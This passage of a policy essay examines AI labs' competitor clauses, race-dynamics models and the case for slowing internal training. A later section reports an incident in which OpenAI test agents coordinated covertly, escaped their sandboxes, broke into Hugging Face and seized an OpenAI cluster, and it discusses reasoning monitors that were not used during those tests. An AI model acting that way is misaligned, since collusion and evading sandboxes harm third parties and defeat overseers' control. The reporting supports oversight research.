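Version 3.0 relies more on disclosure. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case claim by claim, including the claim that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. Claude, Anthropic's own model, also reviews the assessment in the report.

METR reviewed the report's section on automated research, with access to a private version and other internal data. Anthropic considers the threshold in this area crossed if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation plausibly explains a doubling in the rate of AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed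 Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR published its review on 5 November. Five days later, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold for faster AI progress. Anthropic based this claim on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. It did not consider its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, to have crossed the threshold.

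The outside review therefore produced a public disagreement on an important point, which a promise to pause would not have done by itself. But readers can't easily judge who was right. METR disclosed in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. Competition therefore weakens disclosure as well as the promise to pause.

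### A rival releases an unprotected model

Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model that has no safeguards and can help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon. Another developer has an equally capable model behind misuse classifiers, which cost money to run and sometimes block legitimate biologists. That developer wants to know whether it may loosen them.

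Under the "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's framework, the company may lower its own requirements in an area if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support this. Fortune (2025) noted that the framework could allow the release of a Critical model, whereas OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk.

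The condition about staying more protective than the rival is weak in this example because the rival has no safeguards, so almost any refusal or monitoring would satisfy it. The real constraint is OpenAI's judgement about overall risk. The company doesn't have to restore the old safeguards by any set date or after any particular event, even if the rival adds its own.

Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke the marginal-risk section. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI could therefore find lighter safeguards sufficient in an ordinary review, and the framework doesn't require it to announce that as an adjustment.

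For this model, however, Anthropic's policy sets out a plan to keep classifiers for known biological weapons at least as robust as its first ones, whatever other companies do. If Anthropic departs from the safeguards described in a Risk Report, it must disclose any noteworthy change, generally in the next report. The policy therefore doesn't expressly permit it to loosen its classifiers in response to the rival's release.

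Anthropic has more freedom with more dangerous models, for which it promises less protection on its own than it recommends for the whole industry. Even if it concludes that the industry's overall risk is high, it can justify going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk. It can make this argument before any rival has released anything. If it goes ahead on this basis, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how that comparison affected its assessment, state the benefits of proceeding, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

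| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What may it do? | Lower its safeguards, within three conditions | Keep its promised safeguards, but go ahead without meeting its industry-wide recommendations |
| Who decides? | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee provides oversight | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
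| What must it publish? | That it made the change, and evidence that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's | The competitor analysis and its role in the decision, the benefits, and its advocacy efforts |

Anthropic's approval rule is stronger than OpenAI's because the executives who run the business can't approve such a decision alone. OpenAI sets a higher standard for evidence by requiring a comparison with a specific rival.

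Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 April 2026. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, an internal governance body must approve a documented safety case before Google can deploy a model broadly. A rival's release wouldn't remove that step. But Google acknowledges that its security measures bring full benefit only if the industry adopts them widely, which could become an argument for doing less when others do little. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, welcomed the higher security standard but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

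Meta replaced its earlier policy nine days before Google's update. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control.

#### When Anthropic must still wait

Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research. It will delay development and deployment as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can show that it has contained catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs.

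Neither commitment is likely to bind Anthropic in a close race with a careless rival. One requires clear evidence that no competitor is near, which Anthropic will seldom have if leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei said in November. The other no longer applies if even one competitor has weak safeguards, however careful the rest are. The policy therefore leaves the decision to Anthropic's discretion when the company has the most to lose by delaying.

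Since version 3.1, the policy has made explicit that Anthropic may pause even when not required to. In November, the company delayed a training run and paused general release of new frontier models. Its framework required neither step, so a rival can't count on the company to do the same again.

### How small increments add up

The competitor clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic rest on the same marginal-risk reasoning that OpenAI used when it released the full GPT-2. This reasoning is sound when a new model is identical to a dangerous one that anyone can already download, because withholding it protects almost nobody. But most releases are a little more capable, easier to use, or available to more people than existing models, and each one becomes part of the baseline for the next.

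As an invented example, suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack without advanced AI is 2 in 1,000 a year, and the public would tolerate at most 10 in 1,000. Three developers each follow a rule that a release may add no more than 2 in 1,000 to the existing risk.

| Release | Developer | Risk added (per 1,000) | Total risk (per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | – | – | 2 |
| 1 | A | 2 | 4 |
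| 2 | B | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | C | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | A | 2 | 10 |
| 5 | B | 2 | 12 |

Every release satisfies the rule, but together they raise the risk from 2 to 12, which is above the public's limit. Nobody would have approved a single model that raised it that much. No developer looks responsible for the increase, since A and B each added 4 and C added 2. B could fairly say that the fifth release made little difference.

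Both companies avoid part of this problem by measuring some capabilities against a fixed date. OpenAI's High threshold for biology asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons compares a model's help with what would be possible using only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release therefore can't make a model look less capable on these measures. The baseline moves only later, when the developer decides which safeguards the capability calls for.

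Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. In the example, B would have to report the 12 as well as the 2, so outsiders could see the limit approaching. But the policy sets no total at which Anthropic must stop, and OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not "meaningfully" increase applies to each adjustment separately.

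A comparison of capabilities also leaves out how many people a model reaches. Suppose 100,000 people have the hardware and skill to run a rival's open-weight model, while a developer's own service has 100 million users. If one user in a million would try to misuse the dangerous ability, the expected number of misusers is 0.1 for the open model and 100 for the service. The most determined of those 100 would probably seek out the open model anyway, so the added risk comes from people who act on impulse or couldn't set up the open model. The developer would need to estimate how many of them there are before claiming that its release adds almost no risk.

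Two developers may each justify a release by pointing out that the other is about to do the same. Each may be right about the other, but if both had held back, neither could have cited the other's release. OpenAI's clause partly guards against this because it requires proof of what a rival has already done. Anthropic's phrase, risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", is looser because whether a risk is unavoidable can depend on what Anthropic itself does.

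### The case for keeping the clauses

Despite these problems, an unconditional promise might be worse. Safeguards are expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of training and internal use adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors. If a careful company bears such costs while attackers use a rival's unprotected model, the company may lose customers and influence without preventing many attacks.

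In cybersecurity, strict safeguards can increase the danger. Once attackers can download a capable model, a classifier that blocks exploit development mainly hinders defenders who need to confirm that a flaw is real. Loosening the classifier for defenders could reduce the overall risk, but a rule against ever loosening safeguards would forbid that. The argument is much weaker in biology, where defenders have no quick patch.

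A written clause is also better than a promise the company would abandon under pressure. Everyone knows in advance what conditions the company has accepted, and employees, journalists and rivals can check whether it met them. Without the clause, the company might reinterpret a test result or decide that a model fell just short of a threshold. METR's disagreement with Anthropic shows that these thresholds leave plenty of room for that.

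Conditional commitments can also reward caution. If all its rivals can show that they have contained the risk, Anthropic must match them or wait, so each rival knows that adopting strong safeguards won't simply mean losing the lead to a less careful Anthropic. But companies must be able to prove to one another that their safeguards work, which is difficult when they redact the relevant evidence for fear of helping competitors.

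The clauses would be safer with a limit on total risk, measured from a fixed date, that developers couldn't exceed through a series of small increments. One company can't enforce such a limit, because its rivals' releases count towards it too. Nor should a company be the only judge of whether its own release adds little risk, since it stands to profit from that release. Anthropic's policy is largely consistent with this, as it recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough.

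## Why is restraint hard for one developer to sustain?

A developer may want to hold a dangerous model back and still release it too early. One cause is competition, since a company that spends longer on precautions can lose to one that doesn't. Another is that developers can honestly disagree about whether a model is safe. If several of them can each release it, the public gets it as soon as the most optimistic one thinks it is safe, even if all of them care only about the public good. Researchers had described both problems by 2016, long before any developer had a model like Mythos Preview.

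### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

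The result depends on three numbers. The first is the number of teams, n. The second is μ, the upper limit on capability, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. The third is enmity, e, which is how much a team minds losing. At e = 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

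Take the case where no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All of them choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But if it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

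**s = μ / (e × n)**, or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60%. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.08, compared with 0.2 if all five had chosen complete safety. No team gains from the shortcuts, because they all take the same ones and each still has a one in five chance of winning.

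The paper also has formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For μ = 2, they give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

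More teams and more hostility usually make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does knowing rivals' capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. With hostility at e = 1, a lead of 0.3 supports a safety level of just 0.3. However, adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team seldom beats four others.

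The public case seems closest to AI development, because AI companies publish test scores and outsiders measure how far the companies lag behind one another. But the teams in this model choose a safety level only once, for a race with one finish line. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust their speed continuously and reaches the opposite conclusion about secrecy.

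In their model, safety research advances at a fixed pace, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they pace themselves, with the leader pausing until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can sustain itself. Suppose racing together would raise each firm's profits by 20% a year, and safety advances at half the top speed. Keeping to safety's pace would raise profits by 10% a year, so both firms do better by pacing themselves if racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 10% a year. Each may still be tempted to pull ahead, especially if it can hide its capabilities and build a bigger lead before its rival finds out and responds.

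Developers release models every few months, so their situation seems closer to a repeated game than to a one-time choice. News of a close rival only gives a team a reason to hurry if the team chooses once, but firms that interact repeatedly can use that news to check on each other. The repeated game therefore favours openness about internal models.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much three companies would reduce the risk of catastrophe by slowing down, together or alone. The estimates cover the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering for machine learning to surpassing human experts in every field. If the companies race, they get through it in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals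 slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

Gan's figures are illustrative. He took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, and set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at the speed he had assumed. The calculation therefore can't show that companies race, only what their incentives must be like if they do. In his example, companies race mainly because going faster improves their own odds of winning, and to a lesser extent because each bears only part of the danger its speed adds.

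### The most optimistic developer decides

Rivalry isn't necessary for a bad release. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider people who all want what is best for everyone and differ only in their estimates. Say that releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, and that each of n developers has an independent probability p of wrongly thinking otherwise. All of them judge correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one releases the model is

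**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of error, the chance of at least one wrong release is 10% with one developer, 27% with three, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Commercial interest makes a wrong release more likely. If the prospect of revenue raises each developer's chance of error to 20%, the chance with five developers rises from 41% to 67%.

The value of p depends on how bad the release would be. Few people misjudge an obvious catastrophe, whereas somebody will nearly always misjudge a release that is slightly harmful on balance. Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples include the design of the hydrogen bomb, which probably only four governments knew until the late 1970s. All four kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, a magazine that thought nuclear secrecy was bad for public debate, pieced the design together and printed it. GPT-2 followed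 the same pattern on a smaller scale, since it took only one of the groups that had replicated it to put a copy online. (It is doubtful that this release did any harm, but the mechanism would have been the same if it had.)

Sharing information helps if it corrects errors. Connor Leahy decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2 after talking to other researchers. A vote helps even more. If the five developers, each with a 10% chance of error, agreed to follow the majority, they would release wrongly only when three or more of them were mistaken, which happens 0.9% of the time. If they all relied instead on one evaluator who is wrong 10% of the time, the chance of a bad release would be 10%, down from 41% when each decides alone, but all five would make the mistake together.

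Imitation among developers can reduce the risk of a bad release or increase the number of them. If one of the five withholds its model, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the other four wrongly releases its own. If the first company's example halves each one's chance of error, that falls to 19%. But developers also copy releases. If each treats the first release as permission for its own, the chance of at least one bad release stays at 41%, while the expected number rises from 0.5 to about 2.

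A developer can also correct for the unilateralist's curse without consulting others by requiring stronger evidence when more developers could make the same decision. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, one of two decision-makers should act only if it estimates the benefit to be at least 0.54 times the typical error, and one of four should require a benefit at least equal to the typical error. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that the curse applies only to those who ignore their own fallibility, not to everyone, as people assume. This is right in theory, but it offers little reassurance about companies that stand to earn billions from being optimistic.

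Deferring to others can also do harm. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on whether to leak them among those with access. Bostrom and colleagues accept that lone dissenters have often done good, and that extra caution makes things worse where people are already too cautious. The same arithmetic can prevent useful agreements. If a safety pact needs all five developers and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the pact fails 41% of the time. The curse matters most for open-weight models, since nobody can undo their release.

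### When it pays to be careful

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask what would make profit-seeking companies choose caution anyway. All three worked at OpenAI, which published the paper's argument while the staged release of GPT-2 was under way. They start from a game in which each of two companies either develops responsibly or cuts corners. With invented payoffs for one company, it might look like this:

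| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 10 | 2 |
| **Company cuts corners** | 8 | 4 |

If the company thinks its rival will be careful with probability p, caution is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) and cutting corners is worth 8p + 4(1 − p). Caution is the better choice if p is above 50%. When the two companies are closer together, a shortcut is more likely to put one of them ahead. If this raises the 8 to 9, the company must be at least 67% sure that its rival will be careful. If the 8 becomes 11, cutting corners is better even if the rival is certain to be careful. If a company loses less by being careful alone, so that the 2 in the original table rises to 3, the required probability falls to 33%.

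Askell and colleagues derive five factors from this game. Applied to the leading developers of 2026, they give a mixed picture:

| Factor | Meaning | Leading developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the others to be careful | Weak: companies judge their own safeguards and withhold much of the evidence |
| Shared upside | All gain a lot if all are careful | Fairly strong: they would avoid disasters and public backlash |
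| Low exposure | Being careful alone costs little | Disputed |
| Low advantage | Exploiting a careful rival gains little | Weak: the leaders are rarely more than a few months apart |
| Shared downside | All lose a lot if nobody is careful | Strong for a catastrophe, weak for harm to outsiders |

The best evidence on exposure comes from Anthropic. *“I take responsibility”* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed in October that the company first had Mythos-class models in February and waited until June to make them generally available. He thought the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Rivals also sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it. Amodei was answering a critic, so he had reason to stress the sacrifice. Yet in September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had described Anthropic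 as winning the AI race, with two consecutive profitable quarters and a stock market listing on the way. A few months of partial restraint evidently didn't ruin it. But Anthropic was selling other models in the meantime, and a company in third place might not recover so easily.

Shared downside gives developers less reason for restraint than it seems to, because outsiders bear much of the harm. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the patients suffer most and the developer may pay nothing. Askell and colleagues observe that drug companies also want to be first to market, and suggest that they don't compete by cutting safety because regulators, courts and customers penalize them for failures. Even lawsuits have a limited effect, since a company can't pay out more than it owns. It therefore has little financial reason to work harder to prevent a disaster ten times larger than one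 that would already bankrupt it.

When a company shows that it trusts or distrusts its rivals, it gives them a reason to do the same. Evidence about safeguards is therefore useful to competitors as well as to the public, and redacting it makes trust harder to build. For example, a rival would need the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment before relying on Anthropic's caution. Askell and colleagues mention a more direct way to reduce the rewards of racing. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did.

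### "If we don't release it, someone else will"

Developers often justify continuing by saying that stopping would change nothing. *Stop calling it inevitable*, an article about AI and jobs, quotes an essay in which Amodei argued that if one company doesn't build the technology, others will build it "nearly as fast". According to Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical AI moral judgments swamped by competitive forces*, Elon Musk has reasoned that since human-level AI is going to be built, he might as well try to build it first.

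For this to show that a release does no additional harm, four things have to be true:

- A rival will release a model with the same dangerous ability, not merely similar test scores.
- It will do so too soon for anyone to use the time in between.
- Its model will do at least as much harm, with no better safeguards and no fewer users.
- Its decision doesn't depend on what the first company does.

All four were roughly true of GPT-2 by the time OpenAI released the full model. For Mythos Preview, the first was doubtful for months, because open-weight models lagged at building exploits. The argument most often fails on the second. For example, releasing a model now might lead to 30 attacks a month until defenders finish their repairs a year later, or 360 in all. Even if a rival is certain to release an equivalent in four months, waiting until then prevents 120 attacks. If there is instead a 20%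 chance that no rival releases one that year, waiting prevents 168 on average.

The fourth condition is the least secure. In the game with the invented payoffs, a company is careful if it is more than 50% confident in its rival. If a rumour lowers that confidence from 60% to 40%, the company releases its model. The rival had planned to wait, but it responds by releasing its own model, so the rumour seems to have been right and nobody learns of the original plan. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of risk, both racing and restraint can also be stable, and expectations help decide which one happens. Askell and colleagues treat companies as driven only by profit in order to study a bad case, but warn that treating them this way "can be self-fulfilling".

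The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a decision of this kind in 1939. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he realised that splitting uranium might set off an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought it likely that the Germans were working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and started the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. He was right that other scientists would notice the same physics, but he misjudged how close a rival was to using it. A developer today also has to estimate how close its rivals are, and its information is not much better than his was.

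Some critics reject the argument altogether. An ethicist writing in Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* calls it the latest version of an old belief that nobody can stop an innovation once it has begun. Karpf replies that technologies follow money, and that regulation changes where the money is. Both are right that governments could change the outcome, but a company deciding about one model can't assume that they will. *Stop calling it inevitable* also concedes that falling behind is a real disadvantage.

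In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one would do it more safely than the competition, but he is sure that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that made it seem necessary. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) opposes the idea that careful companies must stop whatever the others do, because if the race continues without them, they have given up a lead that they could have used for safety research at the most dangerous point. For example, two careful companies that share a two-month lead over the nearest careless one could both pause for those two months.

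Alexander's version is better than the usual one because it gives a company something specific to do with its lead. But it works only if the company has a lead and is willing to use it up. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month by the time it needs one.

### Racing to the top

Anthropic responds that a leading company can change what its rivals do. The company tries to show that a responsible practice is possible and then lets market pressure spread it. Amodei calls this the race to the top, and distinguishes it from racing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His most concrete example is hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice.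 He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Rivals can also adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

In Askell and colleagues' game, these effects raise the payoff for being careful alone, since caution attracts staff and customers. That would make restraint easier to sustain without any agreement. But Amodei acknowledges a tension, because the approach works better for the company in front, and being in front "also accelerates the field". This differs noticeably from his earlier position. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes a podcast from before the release of Claude 3 in which he said "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models much bigger than everyone else's.

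In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He believes that the best practices on offer are still far from adequate, and that speeding everyone up to spread them is therefore a poor trade. He also points to Amodei's concession that the method works to some extent for a developer that is behind, which weakens the case for leading. He worries a little that applicants praise a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters to recruits.

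Both sides can cite Anthropic's conduct. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin listed nine criticisms, including $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on automating AI research, the end of the unconditional promise to pause, and the company's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with nine sacrifices the company had made, including delaying Mythos, supporting California's AI safety law SB 53 and refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. He defended the change to the pause promise as necessary flexibility and conceded that Anthropic could have handled three of the other matters better. The two lists show that the company sometimes makes sacrifices for safety and sometimes puts speed first, but they don't show whether its conduct made its rivals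 safer or faster, which is what the dispute is about.

If rivals' imitation of Anthropic lowers an industry-wide risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, the gain disappears if the extra speed raises that risk by a ninth. Nobody has measured either effect, but researchers could gather some of the evidence by dating each safety practice at each company and checking whether rivals adopted the practices Anthropic championed sooner than comparable ones it hadn't. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic when it restricted a model of its own within weeks of the Mythos launch, though it already had a vetting scheme. Anthropic may have followed OpenAI when it gave up its unconditional promise to pause, ten months after OpenAI wrote its clause about careless rivals in April 2025. The order of events doesn't prove influence in either case.

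Evidence that Anthropic's releases speed up its rivals would have to come from budgets and training plans. Release dates are weak evidence because GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview too closely for OpenAI to have built it in response. Internal documents could show whether rivals raised their spending or shortened their tests after an Anthropic release, and whether any of them lengthened a schedule after Anthropic delayed a training run in November.

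The claim that a company has to lead is the easiest to check, because Anthropic hasn't always led. It published its first safety framework before it released a model that it claimed was better than OpenAI's GPT-4, and other developers have since adopted similar policies. Anthropic isn't solely responsible for this, because the idea came from METR and later laws gave companies other reasons to adopt it. Still, one of the industry's most widely copied safety practices began to spread while Anthropic was behind, which supports Mowshowitz on this point.

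## Is it enough to delay release, or must training and internal use slow too?

A developer that withholds a model from the public usually keeps using it. Restricting release limits what customers can do, but the model can still speed up the research that produces its successor, cause an accident during training or testing, or be stolen. In July 2026, AI agents running mainly on a model that OpenAI never planned to release broke into another company's servers. In November, Anthropic began slowing its training and internal use as well as its releases. Forecasters estimate that the steps it has taken so far would delay dangerous capabilities by days or weeks.

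### What a withheld model can still do

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. METR's November study of AI research at Anthropic persuaded others. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) treats the study as substantial evidence that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is less than two years away unless somebody slows it down. Jurkovic cites a comparison by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its fast pace, doesn't reach the present speed-up until about March 2027.

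Using a withheld model to speed up research undermines staged release even if nobody misuses the model. Suppose a developer withholds a finished model for six months and would normally take a year to build its successor. If internal use of the withheld model cuts that year to six months, the successor is ready on the day the public gets the original. Defenders have then spent six months preparing for a model that the company has already surpassed.

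Attackers can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes weights and training infrastructure as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states, and recommends that developers protect their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders. Anyone who copies the weights gets the model without its misuse classifiers.

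Accidents are the best documented of these dangers. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable, which it had just learned from its own experience.

### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability, partly to decide what safeguards they would need before release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main model involved was a research model for internal use only, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company ran it with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Each agent (a copy of a model working on one task) ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. The agents were not supposed to communicate.

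To pass, an agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and some were impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks kept trying. They found ways to leave each other messages on a shared internal service, used it to reach the internet, and eventually attacked Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
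|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents crashes the shared service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the service, and agents set up a new message board on it |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
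| 12 July | They extend their control to several groups of Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | Agents gain full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and a security alert starts the investigation that uncovers them |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers'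 data or its products.

The attack gained the agents nothing, because they had already worked out how to produce the hidden strings and OpenAI's automated scorer did not check for cheating. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that it did, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents joined in after noting that the attack was outside their task, while some declined to take part.

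This looks like extreme cheating on a test, and Redwood Research found no sign of a longer-term scheme. Amodei worries about the same behaviour in more capable models. He wrote that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast comes from the chief executive of an OpenAI competitor, but he did not present the problem as OpenAI's alone. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

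No rule about release would have prevented the incident, since OpenAI had no plans to release the main model. A rule could even have made such an incident more likely, because assessing a model between stages means removing some of its safeguards to see what it can do. These tests are riskier when the abilities being tested are more dangerous.

#### Would better safeguards have been enough?

OpenAI already had safeguards that would have helped. It was using automated monitors to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble during much of its training and internal programming work, but not during these tests. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In a new test based on the incident, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and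 software.

People had also missed several warnings. One internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Another found related evidence on 27 June, according to *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). The staff who handled the July crash didn't realise what the agents had been doing, so they rebuilt the service and let the tests resume.

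OpenAI could therefore have prevented much of this without slowing down if it had used its existing tools everywhere and passed on the warnings. But extending the tools took time and staff. The company paused some training, quarantined the research model's weights, and now monitors all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. A slowdown helps in this way only if the developer spends the time on such repairs.

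#### Limits of the outside investigation

Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first messages in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI to read them. They had no access to the internal model that, according to Jackson and Ford, ran 95% of the agents.

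OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the basic terms of the engagement. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but acknowledged that some of its editorial decisions were influenced by fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI, which built the model, chose both the investigators and what they could see. The evidence about what happened during the attack is fairly strong because outsiders read many of the transcripts. But the public depends mainly on OpenAI for information about what happened during training in May and June and how well the repairs work.

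### Anthropic's steps in November

The first delays came in response to accidents. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, soon after OpenAI's two-week pause, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks following two incidents. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the pauses but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Pacing means slowing capability growth, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

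The steps that Amodei announced on 30 November, along with the pause on general release, were closer to that:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called this waiting period an experiment.
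- It is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and other safety work, as Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports.

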